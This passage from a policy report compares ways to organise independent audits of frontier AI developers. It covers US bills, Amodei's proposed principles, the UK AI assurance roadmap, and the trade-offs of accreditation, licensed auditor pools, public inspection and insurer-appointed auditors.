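Under this bill, public employees would have had more than six weeks to examine models directly, while METR had ten working days to run its own tests on Mythos 5.1. The standards would also have given private auditors better criteria to test against than the companies' own rules. Cruz complained that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

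Cruz was working with senators from both parties on a separate draft bill that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those talks had also stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor or defines who would qualify as one.

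### Amodei's proposals for outside testing

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three of them would create work for outside examiners. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the principles in detail.

| Principle | What a developer would have to do | Who is best prepared to check it |
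| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Assess risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Accountants for whether the company did it on time, evaluators for whether the assessment was sound |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to mandatory tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, run by government agencies or by organisations they license | Evaluators and government scientists |
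| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls | A joint team |

The other two principles would limit how far AI may speed up its own development and how fast the whole industry advances.

Government could block the release or internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. An audit finding could then lead the government to block a model. Under the accord, by contrast, an auditor who finds a failed safeguard tells the client's board, which may disagree and release the model anyway.

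Proposals differ considerably on the government's role. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares Anthropic's position with a federal bill, GAAIA, and with OpenAI's plan. GAAIA would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment, while OpenAI's plan would give government only an advisory role. One advantage of going to court is that a judge would hear both the auditor and the developer. But the process could be slow, and a model already released to millions of users is hard to recall.

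Amodei had made a similar case in June, using aircraft inspection as the model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Adding embedded evaluators improves on this, because an aircraft-style inspection before release would miss much of the danger. Leicht argues in *Send Them In* that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training, so government may need to act long before a company has a product to test.

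Licensing would determine which organisations are competent to test a model, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable licensed organisation. The auditor's independence would therefore depend on who appoints it.

Anthropic would be subject to these rules, and could probably afford to comply more easily than a new competitor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been received coolly outside the company. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

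### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The British government has tried to start with the supply of qualified people. UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance:

- certify or register individuals who have the right skills (professionalisation)
- certify particular methods, such as a bias audit
- accredit the firms that do the work

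The UK government's Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap chose certifying individual auditors over certifying audit methods or accrediting audit firms, for which it judged the market too immature. Certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and a certificate would be hard to update as methods improve. Accreditation needs standards to assess firms against, and few existed. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

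Under the plan, a consortium of professional and standards bodies would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that assurance requires, and a list of the information that assurers need from clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also set aside £11 million for new methods of assuring highly capable AI, with applications opening in spring 2026. *AI assurance*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, says it is critical to bring the professions together because so many of them are involved in the work.

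This order makes sense for ordinary business AI. The sector already employed about 12,500 people in Britain, but assurance firms reported trouble finding staff with the full range of skills. Research done with the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that firms train their auditors in house because useful courses are scarce and expensive. It also found that governance auditors and technical assessors need different skills, which is a reason to use joint teams rather than rely on a single all-purpose qualification.

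A register would help much less with frontier models, because the hardest questions about them have no accepted method on which to examine candidates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has written that the science of evaluation is too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge. If evaluators received a professional title now, a board could become more confident in their answers than the evaluators themselves are.

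### Four ways to organise the audits

The table compares four ways governments or the companies could combine existing institutions, assuming that each design covers the accord's six developers.

| | Accreditation | Licensed pool with assigned auditors | Public inspection of private auditors | Appointment by insurers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays the auditor | The developer | A fund that all developers pay into | The developer, with a levy to pay the inspectors | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums |
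| Who chooses the auditor | The developer, from accredited firms | A public body | The developer's board committee | The insurer |
| Who checks the work | The accreditation body, by sampling files and watching audits | The public body, ideally with surprise repeat tests | Public inspectors, from the audit files | The insurer, which loses money if the auditor misses an insured risk |
| Where the experts come from | Audit and certification firms that hire evaluators | Evaluation organisations, universities and audit firms | The same places, plus a staff of inspectors | Evaluators that the insurer employs or hires |

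**Accreditation** would be the quickest to start because the bodies and much of the paperwork already exist. Senator Thom Tillis told reporters on the day of the accord that he had in mind "some sort of a certification", possibly like the international standards for quality management. The cost of accreditation would be small for a large firm but could keep out an evaluation group of ten researchers. According to the British roadmap, many firms avoided one well-known security certification because it was expensive and took six months to a year.

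Accreditation does little about capture, because the developer still picks and pays the auditor. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP for years while PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. Accreditation could confirm that an audit firm has experts, but it would not create more of them, and the assessors would need experts of their own to check.

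**Appointment by insurers** has a long history in engineering. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring and inspecting boilers in 1866, and it had good reason to inspect carefully because it paid when a boiler exploded. But a boiler insurer could learn from many explosions, and the damage from each was small enough to insure. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of the losses from a possible $100 billion AI disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year. An audit that halved the chance would save the public an average of $50 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would refuse to spend $1 million on it.

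Insurers could also compete for six prestigious clients by sending lenient auditors, and developers could go uninsured unless the law required cover. Insurers would have to hire from the same small pool of evaluators as everyone else. The design suits risks with frequent, moderate losses, such as data leaks from AI agents, much better than catastrophic risks.

**Public inspection** would be fairly cheap with only six audits a year. If five inspectors spent two months on each, the work would take 60 person-months a year, or five full-time staff. Unlike the PCAOB, they could read every audit file, and they could also repeat some of the tests. But they would arrive after the auditor had signed the report, and perhaps after the developer had replaced the model.

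Inspectors can also be captured by the firms they inspect. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB who passed on confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million fine to settle charges over this and other misconduct. Staff at an AI inspectorate would face the same temptation, because developers and audit firms can both pay them more. The field is also small. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

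**A licensed pool with assigned auditors** protects independence best, because a developer can't choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. It resembles the reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully, and the resemblance is closer if a second team repeats some of the work without warning. A fund to pay for six audits at the second of *Frontier AI Auditing*'s four levels would need at least $6 million a year, which developers could easily afford.

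Politics would be a bigger obstacle than cost. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never adopted the system. AI developers would also have a strong incentive to lobby over who gets a licence, so they could end up capturing the body that appoints auditors instead of the auditors themselves.

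The pool of evaluators is also very small. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce all have agreements to work inside OpenAI, and three of them hoped for further access or assessments there. A public body looking for an evaluator with no such ties might rule out all four and have very few others to choose from. If it had two qualified candidates, OpenAI could prepare for both, even if the body chose between them at random.

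An appointing body could start with compliance reviews, which several audit firms are already qualified to do, and assign them to those firms at random from the first year. For dangerous-capability tests, it could openly appoint the best available evaluator, publish that evaluator's ties to the developer, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work.
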